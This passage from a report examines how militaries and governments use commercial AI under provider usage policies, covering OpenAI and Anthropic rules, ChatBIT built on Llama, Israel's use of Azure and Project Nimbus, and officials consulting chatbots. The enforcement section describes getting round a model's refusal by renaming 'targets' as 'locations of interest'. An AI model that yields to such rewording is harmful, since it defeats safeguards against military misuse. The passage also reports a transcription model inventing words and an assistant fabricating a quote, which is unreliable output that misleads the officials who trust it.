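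OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work at the end of February 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that the contract lets the military use the models for "all lawful purposes", and that the limit on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control. If law and policy stopped requiring it, this limit would presumably no longer apply. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI offered no proof that its limits would hold.

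OpenAI also argued in its announcement that other AI companies had "relied primarily on usage policies" as their safeguard in national security work, and that its own combination of protections was better. This may well be true of classified work in Washington, but the same argument implies that safeguards are weaker when a ministry uses a model without an agreement. The ministry then has only the usage policy, the model's training and whatever monitoring the provider does.

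The human rights group Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 to ask about military use. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published *Global* (2026). OpenAI's reply (2026) described its restrictions on commercial users separately from its Pentagon agreement. OpenAI said that under the agreement, technical guardrails would refuse or redirect prohibited requests and its embedded staff would provide oversight. If it found a breach, OpenAI said it would "work with the Department to remediate". The reply did not mention ending the Pentagon's access, whereas OpenAI warns ordinary users that they may lose access if they break its rules.

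In July 2026 OpenAI published *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, which sets out its principles for deciding what governments may do with its models. The company wrote that democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and defend critical infrastructure, and that elected institutions, more than companies, should answer the hardest questions. It named Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland and the Netherlands as new partners in a cyber defence programme. Britain already had a separate partnership.

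The principles allow more than the public usage policy suggests. OpenAI writes that targeting uses are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process require "heightened scrutiny". It also does not rule out offensive operations or intelligence work. The ban on mass surveillance covers a government's own population and other people within its jurisdiction, so it would not by itself stop an approved partner from monitoring people in another country. OpenAI expects to work first with the United States and its allies, but an alliance alone is not enough. It will also consider how democratic the partner is and how well courts and legislators oversee its agencies.

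OpenAI compares its future decisions under these principles to case law. It promises to share that precedent "with the company", within legal and security limits, and to announce any resulting change to the principles. A foreign ministry deciding whether to apply may therefore be unable to find out how OpenAI treated a similar request.

### The revisions of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both revised their public policies in October 2026. OpenAI's changes took effect on 20 November. OpenAI now bans use for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Any approval covers only the named partner, use and conditions. OpenAI also widened a restriction in its *Usage policies* (2025), which barred automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review in areas including national security. The new rule covers "actions", which include decisions,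 transactions and other steps that affect a person's rights or safety, and adds intelligence to the list of areas.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. The company presented most of the changes as clarifications, as it had with its *Usage Policy update* (2025), which restated the rules on law enforcement more simply. The new version responds to weapons development, surveillance and influence operations that the company observed over the previous year, according to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). The company had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), citing The Verge.

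Anthropic's weapons ban now expressly covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement" and the arming of drones. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) warns companies that build on Claude not to dismiss a change just because Anthropic calls it a clarification, since a customer or legal department can now cite the explicit wording against them. The same would apply to an integrator that sells to an army.

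The table lists the public rules alongside the special arrangements. The rules for Llama, Mistral's models and DeepSeek's R1 are in the licence that came with each release, and a later licence does not change the terms of files people have already downloaded.

| Provider | Public rules | Special arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No weapons development, procurement or use; security, police and intelligence work only with approval | Case-by-case approval for partners; Pentagon agreement for classified work |
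| Anthropic | No weapons or targeting software; no tracking of people without consent, including for "battlefield management" | Tailored contracts for "certain governmental customers" |
| Google (generative AI policy of December 2024) | No facilitating of violence; no tracking of people without consent; no general military ban | Pentagon award of July 2025 |
| Microsoft (code of conduct for enterprise AI services) | No ongoing surveillance without valid consent; human oversight of decisions with serious effects on people; no general military ban | Separate cloud regions and contracts for American agencies |
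| Meta (Llama 4, April 2025) | No military, warfare or espionage uses | Exception for American agencies, their contractors and listed allies |
| Mistral (models under the Apache 2.0 licence) | No restriction on military use in the licence | Framework agreement with the French armed forces ministry |
| DeepSeek (R1, January 2025) | No restriction on military use in the licence | None needed for the downloaded model |

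DeepSeek, a Chinese company, loosened its rules within a few weeks of Google and attracted far less comment. The licence for its V3 model, released in December 2024, barred using it "for military use in any way". In January 2025 the company released R1, the model that made it famous, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone do almost anything with the files.

### Three tasks on an ordinary subscription

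Suppose the hypothetical analyst's ministry has an ordinary subscription and no special agreement. It wants to translate an intercepted radio message, rank a list of suspects and plan a patrol.

Translating the message is the easiest of the three tasks and perhaps the one users are least likely to think is restricted. OpenAI's policy treats it as an intelligence purpose, so the ministry needs approval first. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* does not ban intelligence work in general, but it forbids users to track a person without consent by monitoring communications, including by analysing data they collected earlier. This clearly covers the translation if the ministry is following a particular commander, though whether it applies is debatable if nobody knows who was speaking. However, Anthropic thought in 2024 that selected agencies needed an exception for foreign intelligence analysis, which suggests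 that it does not regard such work as open to everyone else.

Google's policy and Microsoft's code are more permissive here, at least in their wording. Both restrict tracking people without consent, and neither mentions translation for an army. The ministry could reasonably conclude that the rules allowed translating a single message but not a system for translating everything from one person's phone. It would be less sure about the many cases in between.

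Anthropic's rules are firmer on ranking suspects. They ban users from making or even suggesting decisions on whom to investigate, arrest or charge, and a ranked list is surely a suggestion. If the "suspects" are enemy fighters and the list is for strikes, the ban on targeting software also applies. OpenAI requires approval for police and intelligence purposes, and separately bans predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Under Google's and Microsoft's rules, whether the ranking is allowed depends mainly on whether a person supervises the outcome and whether the data came from tracking people without consent. A ministry could probably meet the supervision condition on paper by having an officer sign the list.

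Planning a patrol is the hardest case under Anthropic's rules. The policy gives "battlefield management", a term that seems to cover patrols, as an example of tracking people without their consent. Choosing a route from the latest known positions of local militia leaders involves tracking people, but choosing one from a road map and a weather forecast does not. Anthropic could settle the question by defining the term, but the policy does not do so. Under OpenAI's simpler rule, a military patrol is a national security purpose, so planning one needs approval regardless of the information used. Google and Microsoft have no rule that clearly forbids patrol planning.

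Meta's licence forbids all three requested uses unless the ministry belongs to a state on Meta's list. The licences of R1 and Mistral's open models allow them. Even where a licence permits the use, the interception may still break the country's own law, and the patrol remains subject to the laws of war.

A ministry that wanted to stay within OpenAI's rules would have to apply, describing the use and its safeguards and committing to conditions. These are in effect the first steps of a procurement. In a state without a defence AI programme, it is unclear who would write the application, though the analyst probably would not.

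### How providers detect and punish a breach

A usage policy becomes binding through the contract that refers to it. Anthropic can warn users who break its rules, slow or limit their service, suspend them or close their accounts. OpenAI also says violators may lose access, and it lets customers appeal. These penalties matter to a company whose product depends on one model, but a ministry with sixty subscriptions can switch providers the same afternoon. No provider seems likely to sue a sovereign state for using its model to plan a patrol.

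Lists of eligible countries apply earlier, at registration and payment. OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists exclude China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies controlled by owners in unsupported regions, wherever the companies are located. Cornelißen notes that the October 2026 revision explains more clearly who is excluded because of location or ownership. But the lists sort customers by country, so a defence ministry in a supported country sees the same registration page as civilian customers, which does not tell its staff that most of their work needs approval.

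Providers also use software to check prompts and answers for signs of prohibited use, and staff examine some of the cases it flags. Anthropic's reports of attempts to build weapons software suggest that this can work, since code for steering a missile looks unlike most other code. An intercepted message is harder to identify as military. "We arrive at the bridge at six" could come from an enemy platoon or a wedding party, and the provider sees only a request to translate it. A summary of field reports likewise resembles any other office summary unless the reports mention weapons or targets.

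The model can also refuse. Providers train their models to decline some requests whatever the contract permits, and these refusals are the part of enforcement that ordinary users see. They frustrate soldiers doing legitimate work, because military language is full of things that civilian models learn to avoid. The Pentagon apparently tried to negotiate fewer refusals with OpenAI. Official papers reportedly show that it asked for a system that would rarely refuse, according to *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026). A small ministry lacks that bargaining power. Its staff can only rephrase the question, for example by asking a model that declined to rank "targets" to rank "locations of interest" instead, which it may well do.

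A provider's last resort is to close an account, which requires knowing whose account it is. Anthropic forbids people to evade a ban by opening another account, but if officers register with private addresses, closing one account may stop one officer for only a day. The provider will also not notify the ministry, since the ministry was never the customer.

### Resellers and isolated networks

A provider can see less of what customers do with its model when they reach it through another company. Anthropic's policy binds people who use Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller, but the company may not see what they type. In its terms for Claude on Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) stated that it received usage data, such as the volume of a customer's usage, to monitor compliance, and that this data excluded customer content. Volume might reveal that a ministry is suddenly processing a million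 documents, but not whether it is translating invoices or intercepted communications.

Those terms also required customers to use "reasonable efforts" to make their own users comply, and to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. An integrator that put Claude into an intelligence product therefore had to try to make its military buyer follow Anthropic's terms, even though that buyer was paying it. Microsoft, too, has let approved customers of its OpenAI service on Azure turn off the storage of prompts for human review. Its best-known action against a military customer, an Israeli intelligence unit, came in 2025 after a newspaper investigation.

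OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to power their own features. The rule should cover a reseller offering OpenAI's models under another name, but many integrators' products would fall outside it. These integrators must still follow the rest of the policy, including the rule on national security, and OpenAI depends on them to tell it what their customers are doing.

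A provider can't see how its model is used on an isolated network, one with no internet connection, unless the customer arranges it. Intelligence agencies use such networks to keep outsiders, including suppliers, from seeing their work. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is meant to compensate with staff inside the project and technical controls in the system, but OpenAI accepts in its principles that in highly sensitive settings its "visibility may appropriately be limited". It wants government overseers to provide the missing oversight, with audit logs where the risk justifies them. That plan is sensible in a country whose overseers have the clearance and the skill, but without them, the users of a model on an isolated network choose which rules to follow.

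### ChatBIT

Providers' rules are hardest to enforce on open-weight models, and the best-documented case comes from China. In June 2024 six researchers from three Chinese institutions published a paper on ChatBIT, a question-and-answer model for military use. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. Reuters brought the paper to wide attention on 1 November 2024.

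The researchers had taken an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters and trained it further on military dialogue so that it could gather and process intelligence and provide information for operational decisions. They wrote that they might later use it for strategic planning, simulation and command decisions. They reported that it was about 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 but did not explain how they had measured this. Nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese unit used it.

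ChatBIT's abilities are easily overstated. Joelle Pineau, who then led AI research at Meta, said the team had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" next to the data behind most such models. Meta had an interest in playing the project down, but her comparison was fair. The paper is much better evidence about the limits of Meta's licence. Meta correctly said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, but that had not stopped the team. The licence allowed Meta to end the agreement and then required the user to delete the files, but Meta could not check whether anyone had done so or switch off a copy on a computer in Beijing.

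Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced its exception for American agencies. This gave the agencies and their contractors legal permission to use its models, which matters to organisations that can be held to a contract. The Chinese researchers had already used Meta's model without permission.

Today a similar team would not need to breach a licence. It could start from R1, one of Mistral's models, or gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache licence. In the gpt-oss usage policy, OpenAI asks users to comply with applicable law and includes no clause on military or intelligence work. The gpt-oss models are older and weaker than those behind ChatGPT in late 2026, but a ministry that needs OpenAI's approval to translate an intercept in ChatGPT can download gpt-oss and do the same work without approval.

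## Israel's use of commercial cloud and language models, 2021 to 2026

A provider can switch off a service it hosts, though it can't recall an open-weight model. Microsoft did this to an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025, after journalists reported what the unit kept on the company's servers. Israel is the best-documented case of an army using ordinary cloud and language services in a war, thanks to leaked documents, anonymous officers and Microsoft's own posts.

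Israel has a defence AI programme. By early 2021 its army had built its own software for suggesting targets, and it employs large numbers of intelligence specialists. The commercial products handled supporting tasks such as storing, transcribing, translating and searching data. A state without such software or specialists can buy the same products, but Israel's experience is a poor guide to how well that state would use them.

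### The Associated Press investigation

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) published *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). It reported that the Israeli army's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The data that the army kept on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024, about 350 times the space needed for every book in the Library of Congress. The army's use of Microsoft's computing power grew by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war.

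These figures come from internal company information. According to DT Next's *As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise*, the reporters also interviewed six current and former members of the army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most of them spoke anonymously.

AP gave no starting quantity for the 200-fold rise, and the army may have used these models very little before the attack, when GPT-4 was less than seven months old. The figure also measures consumption for any purpose, so translating an invoice counts the same way as translating a phone call. The company data showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but not which OpenAI models.

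The rise was partly due to a shortage of server capacity. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the army's top information technology officer, said in a 2024 presentation that the war had strained the army's own servers. She said AI had brought "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza, as the logos of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services appeared on the screen behind her.

The Israeli army was already a large Microsoft customer before the war. Irish Examiner's *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, a longer version of the AP report, describes a three-year, $133 million contract from 2021, which made Israel Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. The army's agreements listed at least 635 subscriptions under project code words or the names of divisions, units or bases. Dozens of units bought Azure services, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked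 documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*.

Israel's defence ministry thus procured Microsoft's cloud by signing a large contract for it, but neither the army nor Microsoft has said publicly whether anyone tested the translation tools on Arabic phone calls before analysts relied on them.

OpenAI told AP that it had no partnership with the Israeli army. This can be true even though the army used OpenAI's models, because it bought them through Azure. DCD's *Microsoft deepened relationship with Israel's military during Israel-Gaza war* reports an allegation that the army gained access to GPT-4 after OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024. The peak in March fits that account, but the war and a new product could have caused it without a policy change.

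### From an intercepted call to a target

The process has five steps, based on what an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems told AP and on the army's statement about human checks.

1. The army gathers phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance and compiles them on Azure.
2. Software transcribes the speech and translates it.
3. Analysts search the text. The officer said he used Azure to find terms and patterns quickly, such as a conversation between two people in a 50-page document, or passages in which people gave each other directions.
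4. Analysts cross-check what they find with the army's own targeting systems, which can help pinpoint a location. They also check in the other direction, from the targeting systems to the intercepts.
5. Analysts and high-ranking officers examine each proposed target independently and weigh the military advantage against the collateral damage, according to the army.

The army's own systems are used at the fourth step. Gospel sorts through digitised intelligence and suggests targets to strike. Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, using information such as family ties and intercepted calls. A transcript made with a commercial tool could therefore affect a person's score even if no one at Microsoft or OpenAI had worked on Lavender.

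One intelligence officer told AP he had seen the army make targeting mistakes because software had mistranslated Arabic into Hebrew. AP did not identify the translation tool or describe the consequences of the mistakes. The officer also said that the data in people's profiles was sometimes wrong, and that the system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants.

The army replied that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated phone conversation used to identify a target. It said of its AI tools in general, "They make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and added that they had often helped reduce civilian casualties. It declined to answer detailed questions about commercial products.

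Mistakes can happen despite the rule, because people break rules and reviewers miss things. Reviewers may also need the original audio to catch an error. An intercepted call appears in a person's profile with the time, names and numbers, but listening to the audio takes an extra step. OpenAI has acknowledged that its Whisper transcription model can invent words nobody spoke, and a reviewer who reads only the transcript may not notice.

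The pace of work makes it harder to review each target carefully. Tal Mimran, who spent ten years as a reserve legal officer in the Israeli army, told AP that a team of up to 20 people used to need a day or more to review and approve one airstrike, but that the army was now approving hundreds a week with AI systems. He said some people might be lazy and others "afraid to go against the machine". The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) recounts that one source told +972 Magazine that officers using Lavender often spent only about 20 seconds on a target. The army denies that Lavender is an automated kill list and says such systems assist analysts without replacing their decisions.

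Tracing a death to any one tool in this process is very hard. In November 2023 an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit Hoda Hijazi's car, killing her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to AP that it was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer thought AI had probably picked out a residence and people in the target room had then decided to strike. The officer said the error could have happened at any point. The army denied using AI during the strike itself but would not say whether AI had helped select the target. AP did not link a commercial model to these deaths.

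Almost any government can buy the storage, translation and search used in the first three steps. In a state with no system like Gospel, a person has to do the fourth step and move the information from a summary to a target list, as the planner did in the invented ministry. Israel also had Arabic-speaking officers to assign to the review. A smaller army may have only a few soldiers who understand the language it intercepts, and that shortage would be its main reason for wanting machine translation.

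### Project Nimbus

The army also used Google's and Amazon's clouds. In 2021 these companies won Project Nimbus, a seven-year, $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli state. The finance ministry's accountant general led the project through the Government Procurement Administration, according to the government's description in KQED's *Protesting Project Nimbus*. Nimbus was thus a government-wide purchase, with the army as one of many customers.

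Google expected the Nimbus cloud contract to bring in about $525 million from Israel's defence ministry between 2021 and 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government, according to internal documents described in *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Google has said that Nimbus is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

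Google's ordinary terms apparently do not apply to Nimbus. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) quotes an official overview of the contract: "Adjusted Terms of Service are the only terms that shall apply". The finance ministry calls those terms confidential. According to the overview, the government may also make any use of any service in the suppliers' catalogue.

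The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a republished +972 Magazine investigation from October 2025, draws on leaked finance ministry documents, including a final version of the contract. The documents reportedly bar Google and Amazon from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches the companies' terms of service. A company that imposed restrictions would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. The only limits on Israel's use are Israeli law, copyright and a ban on reselling the technology.

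Israeli officials wanted this protection because they feared that employees, shareholders or foreign courts would push the companies to cut off service. They also reportedly required a company to alert Israel secretly if a foreign court ordered it to hand over Israeli data and keep quiet about it. The company would send Israel a small payment that encoded the dialling code of the court's country. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations.

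Before Google bid on Project Nimbus, its staff wrote in an internal report that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). A human rights consultancy that Google had hired recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli army. Google also planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information they could not share with the company. Some Google staff might therefore learn what a military customer was doing while the executives responsible for the usage policy did not.

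The documents in the New York Times report indicate that Israel refused to put Google's AI principles into the contract but said that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. Google still says that both apply to Nimbus. The right to suspend may refer to the adjusted terms, which would make it much narrower than it sounds, but outsiders can't check this while the terms are secret. When reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer in 2021 whether the companies could end the service, he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." His answer and the leaked contract make the narrower reading more likely.

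After Starlink's failures in Ukraine, a contract that bars a provider from withdrawing service looks attractive, and Gupta recommends one to middle powers. Nimbus reportedly contains such a clause. It protects the government from a provider's arbitrary decisions, but it also stops the provider from acting when the government misuses the product. Israel could get this clause because it had a $1.2 billion contract to award, and Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept its conditions. A small ministry that rents the same services by credit card has to accept the standard terms.

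### Microsoft's first review

Microsoft had no Nimbus contract, so its ordinary terms applied to the Israeli defence ministry. Those terms required human oversight and access controls, and prohibited using Microsoft's services to harm people in ways the law forbids.

On 15 May 2025, after protests by employees and the AP report, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review. The company had investigated internally, hired an outside firm, interviewed dozens of employees and studied documents. It found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It confirmed that it supplied the ministry with software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation. It had also given emergency help to find hostages in the weeks after the October attack, approving some requests and refusing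 others.

Microsoft wrote in the post that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds supplied by other companies. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it added. The finding of no evidence therefore did not cover some of the systems where the army was most likely to do sensitive work.

Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft did not publish the outside firm's report or name the firm. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told them it was remarkable for a company to dictate terms of use to a government in a war, and compared it to a tank manufacturer restricting what its tanks could be used for. Unlike a tank manufacturer, which knows it has sold a weapon, Microsoft had sold storage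 and translation that the army could use for payroll or for picking targets.

### Unit 8200's stored calls

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly equivalent to America's National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* relies on 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on leaked Microsoft documents.

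The project began in late 2021, when Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle. Until then the unit had stored the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. Microsoft's Azure cloud had room for the calls of millions, and sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour". By July 2025 the Israeli military kept about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, enough for some 200 million hours of recordings, though it is unclear from the documents how much of it belonged to Unit 8200.

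Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the stored calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the calls were often a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer described searching the calls for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good reason. Several sources also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. All the testimony is anonymous, and it includes no count of strikes or prevented attacks.

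Israeli government lawyers examined the project for at least one kind of risk, losing access to the cloud. In 2022 the justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting the service, a reasonable worry for a state storing intelligence abroad. The warning did not cover the risk of hitting the wrong person because of a bad recording or transcript.

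Microsoft replied that its work with Unit 8200 had been about cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The army stated that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data and never had. This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's May post, in which the company listed Azure among its services to the defence ministry.

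Microsoft's headquarters may have known much less about the unit's work than the staff closer to it. Microsoft engineers worked with the unit daily, according to one internal document, and some were veterans of Unit 8200. An intelligence source said that executives at the Israeli subsidiary had heard enough about full servers and audio files to guess the purpose. A provider's staff get no such hints if a ministry has only an ordinary subscription and no engineers helping it.

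### The services that Microsoft ended

Nine days after The Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September 2025, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He wrote that Microsoft had found evidence in the review supporting elements of The Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

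The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and the company never opened the customer's files. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose reports came partly from "sources outside Microsoft that had information we could not access".

Microsoft's terms had banned mass surveillance of civilians throughout, but its first review found no breach, and it acted only after insiders had talked to journalists. Enforcement of this kind depends on leaks and on reporters who care about the war, and a small state in a less prominent conflict may attract neither.

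Microsoft's decision also rested on narrower grounds than much of the coverage suggested. The company acted to keep its services from supporting the mass surveillance of civilians. It did not find that anyone had used Azure to choose targets, and it could hardly have confirmed or ruled that out because it had not opened the files.

Campaigners thought Microsoft had done too little. A spokesperson for No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, called the decision unprecedented but said it covered "only a small subset of services to only one unit", though SiliconANGLE (2025) gives slightly different wording. In October, several rights groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military or other government bodies, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses*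 (2025). Microsoft had explained itself, but Google and Amazon gave no substantive answer when EFF, an American digital rights group, asked about their own human rights promises.

### The controls of June 2026

Microsoft closed the matter on 4 June 2026. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* stated that Covington had finished its work and that the factual findings had not changed. Microsoft had also given the defence ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

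The company announced five sets of changes. It will strengthen its reviews of national security contracts before signing them and reassess how it oversees employees who hold security clearances outside the United States. It will review its policies periodically as circumstances change, for example when a project grows or a war begins. Employees will get clearer guidance on acceptable use, and they can already report concerns anonymously through the Trusted Technology Review channel.

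The part of Microsoft's summary on clearances is probably the most revealing, because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may learn things that the law forbids them to repeat to their own managers. The Decoder cites a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026, and Microsoft France temporarily took over its management. The summary does not mention his departure.

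These measures should make it harder for a large intelligence project to get through a sales office unquestioned. But they do not let Microsoft see what a customer does after signing, and they apply most clearly to deals already labelled as national security work. An office licence bought by a finance ministry, or an Azure account opened by a military programmer, might never reach the stricter review.

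### What moved and what stayed

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, before Microsoft's decision, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the army commented. If the transfer went ahead under Nimbus, the calls went to a provider that had reportedly agreed by contract never to cut off access as Microsoft had.

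The army had already used Amazon's cloud to find out who was inside a building where a senior Hamas commander was hiding among hundreds of refugees and sick people, according to an intelligence source cited in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft fuel Israeli military aggression in Israel's war on Gaza*. The army called off the strike, partly because it did not know exactly where the commander was and partly because it feared damage to Israel's image. In this case, the stored data may have helped spare civilians.

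Most of Microsoft's business with the ministry continued, including its cybersecurity work. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) described the company as still a key supplier to the army. Microsoft's June 2026 summary still listed Azure and AI services, including translation, among those it provides to the ministry. Units that Microsoft had not cut off could therefore still use its services for the translation step in the process that AP described.

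The ministry's relationship with Microsoft is nonetheless shrinking. Globes reported that the ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, and that defence IT units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Microsoft would mainly supply simpler products such as desktop software. Few states could change suppliers this way, but Israel already had a second cloud contract and the staff to carry out the move.

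In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on court filings in the American prosecution of Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had collected 50 recordings of calls on his phone lines and given six to the FBI. A Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to open the originals since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi asked the court to halt the authentication of the six copies. No ruling had been reported by mid-October.

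## Officials, officers and smaller states turn to commercial assistants, 2023 to 2026

An official's use of a chat assistant leaves far fewer records than Microsoft's work for Unit 8200, which produced invoices, engineers' messages and meeting notes that insiders could leak. Most of the evidence for such use comes from remarks to journalists, notices to staff, and governments' replies to parliaments and freedom of information requests. These sources are thin, but many are first-hand, and they cover countries that seldom appear in reporting on AI in war.

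### What leaders and officers have admitted

In the summer of 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He said he asked questions such as what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite, and that his colleagues also used AI in their everyday work. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) describes the backlash. Critics replied that voters had elected Kristersson, not ChatGPT. Technology experts worried that he might base decisions on wrong answers and that sensitive state information might be used to train later models. His press secretary, Tom Samuelsson, said that nothing security-sensitive went into the tools and that they served "more as a sounding board".

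Kristersson admitted to using commercial assistants habitually, but he did not mention a defence question or any decision that an answer had changed. It is also unclear what kind of account he used, whether anyone had set its privacy controls, and what he typed. Samuelsson's assurance covers only secrecy. A provider can still learn what a government is considering from a question that contains no secrets, and the answer can still be wrong.

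In a major speech, Kristersson's deputy, Ebba Busch, used a quotation that ChatGPT had invented and attributed it to the journalist Elina Pahnke, according to the OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025). The OECD labels its summary as AI-generated, so it is a poor source for details, but Busch's public apology makes the main fact fairly secure. The speech had nothing to do with military planning, but a false sentence in a confidential brief may never reach someone who, like Pahnke, could point out the error.

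More is known about how Peter Kyle used a commercial assistant when he was Britain's technology secretary, because New Scientist found out what he had asked it. He asked why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Neither question concerned security. Without such disclosures, the public has to rely on what politicians choose to say in interviews.

In the best-known military example, Major General William "Hank" Taylor, the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters at an army conference in October 2025 that "Chat and I are really close lately". DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* is a first-hand account of the briefing. "Chat" is slang for AI chatbots in general, and Taylor did not name a product. He said he had been working with his soldiers on individual decision-making and was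 "trying to build models to help all of us". His command regularly used AI to predict its needs for supplies, maintenance and other support. He was also enthusiastic about using AI to write weekly reports and, in intelligence, to predict events.

Taylor was referring to personal decisions that affected "not only me, but my organization and overall readiness". That category is broad, since a commander's choices about training and staffing affect whether an army is ready to fight. But he did not describe asking ChatGPT how to fight North Korea, and he did not say which system he used, whether the army had approved it, what information he entered, or whether an answer had ever changed an order.

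Taylor also had rules to follow. The American services have different policies, but they broadly favour approved, government-developed tools over public ones and tell users to verify the output. A general in a country without such rules could use a commercial assistant in the same way, probably with fewer reporters present to hear about it.

### New Zealand: an assistant inside the existing licence

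On 16 October 2025 somebody asked New Zealand's Ministry of Defence which AI tools its staff could use, and requested the rules, the number of paid licences and the risk assessments. *Response to Your Official Information Act Request* (2025), the ministry's reply, names one approved tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the ministry gets through a broader licence for Microsoft 365 office software. The New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF), a separate organisation that includes the army, navy and air force, manages that licence and supplies the ministry's computer services.

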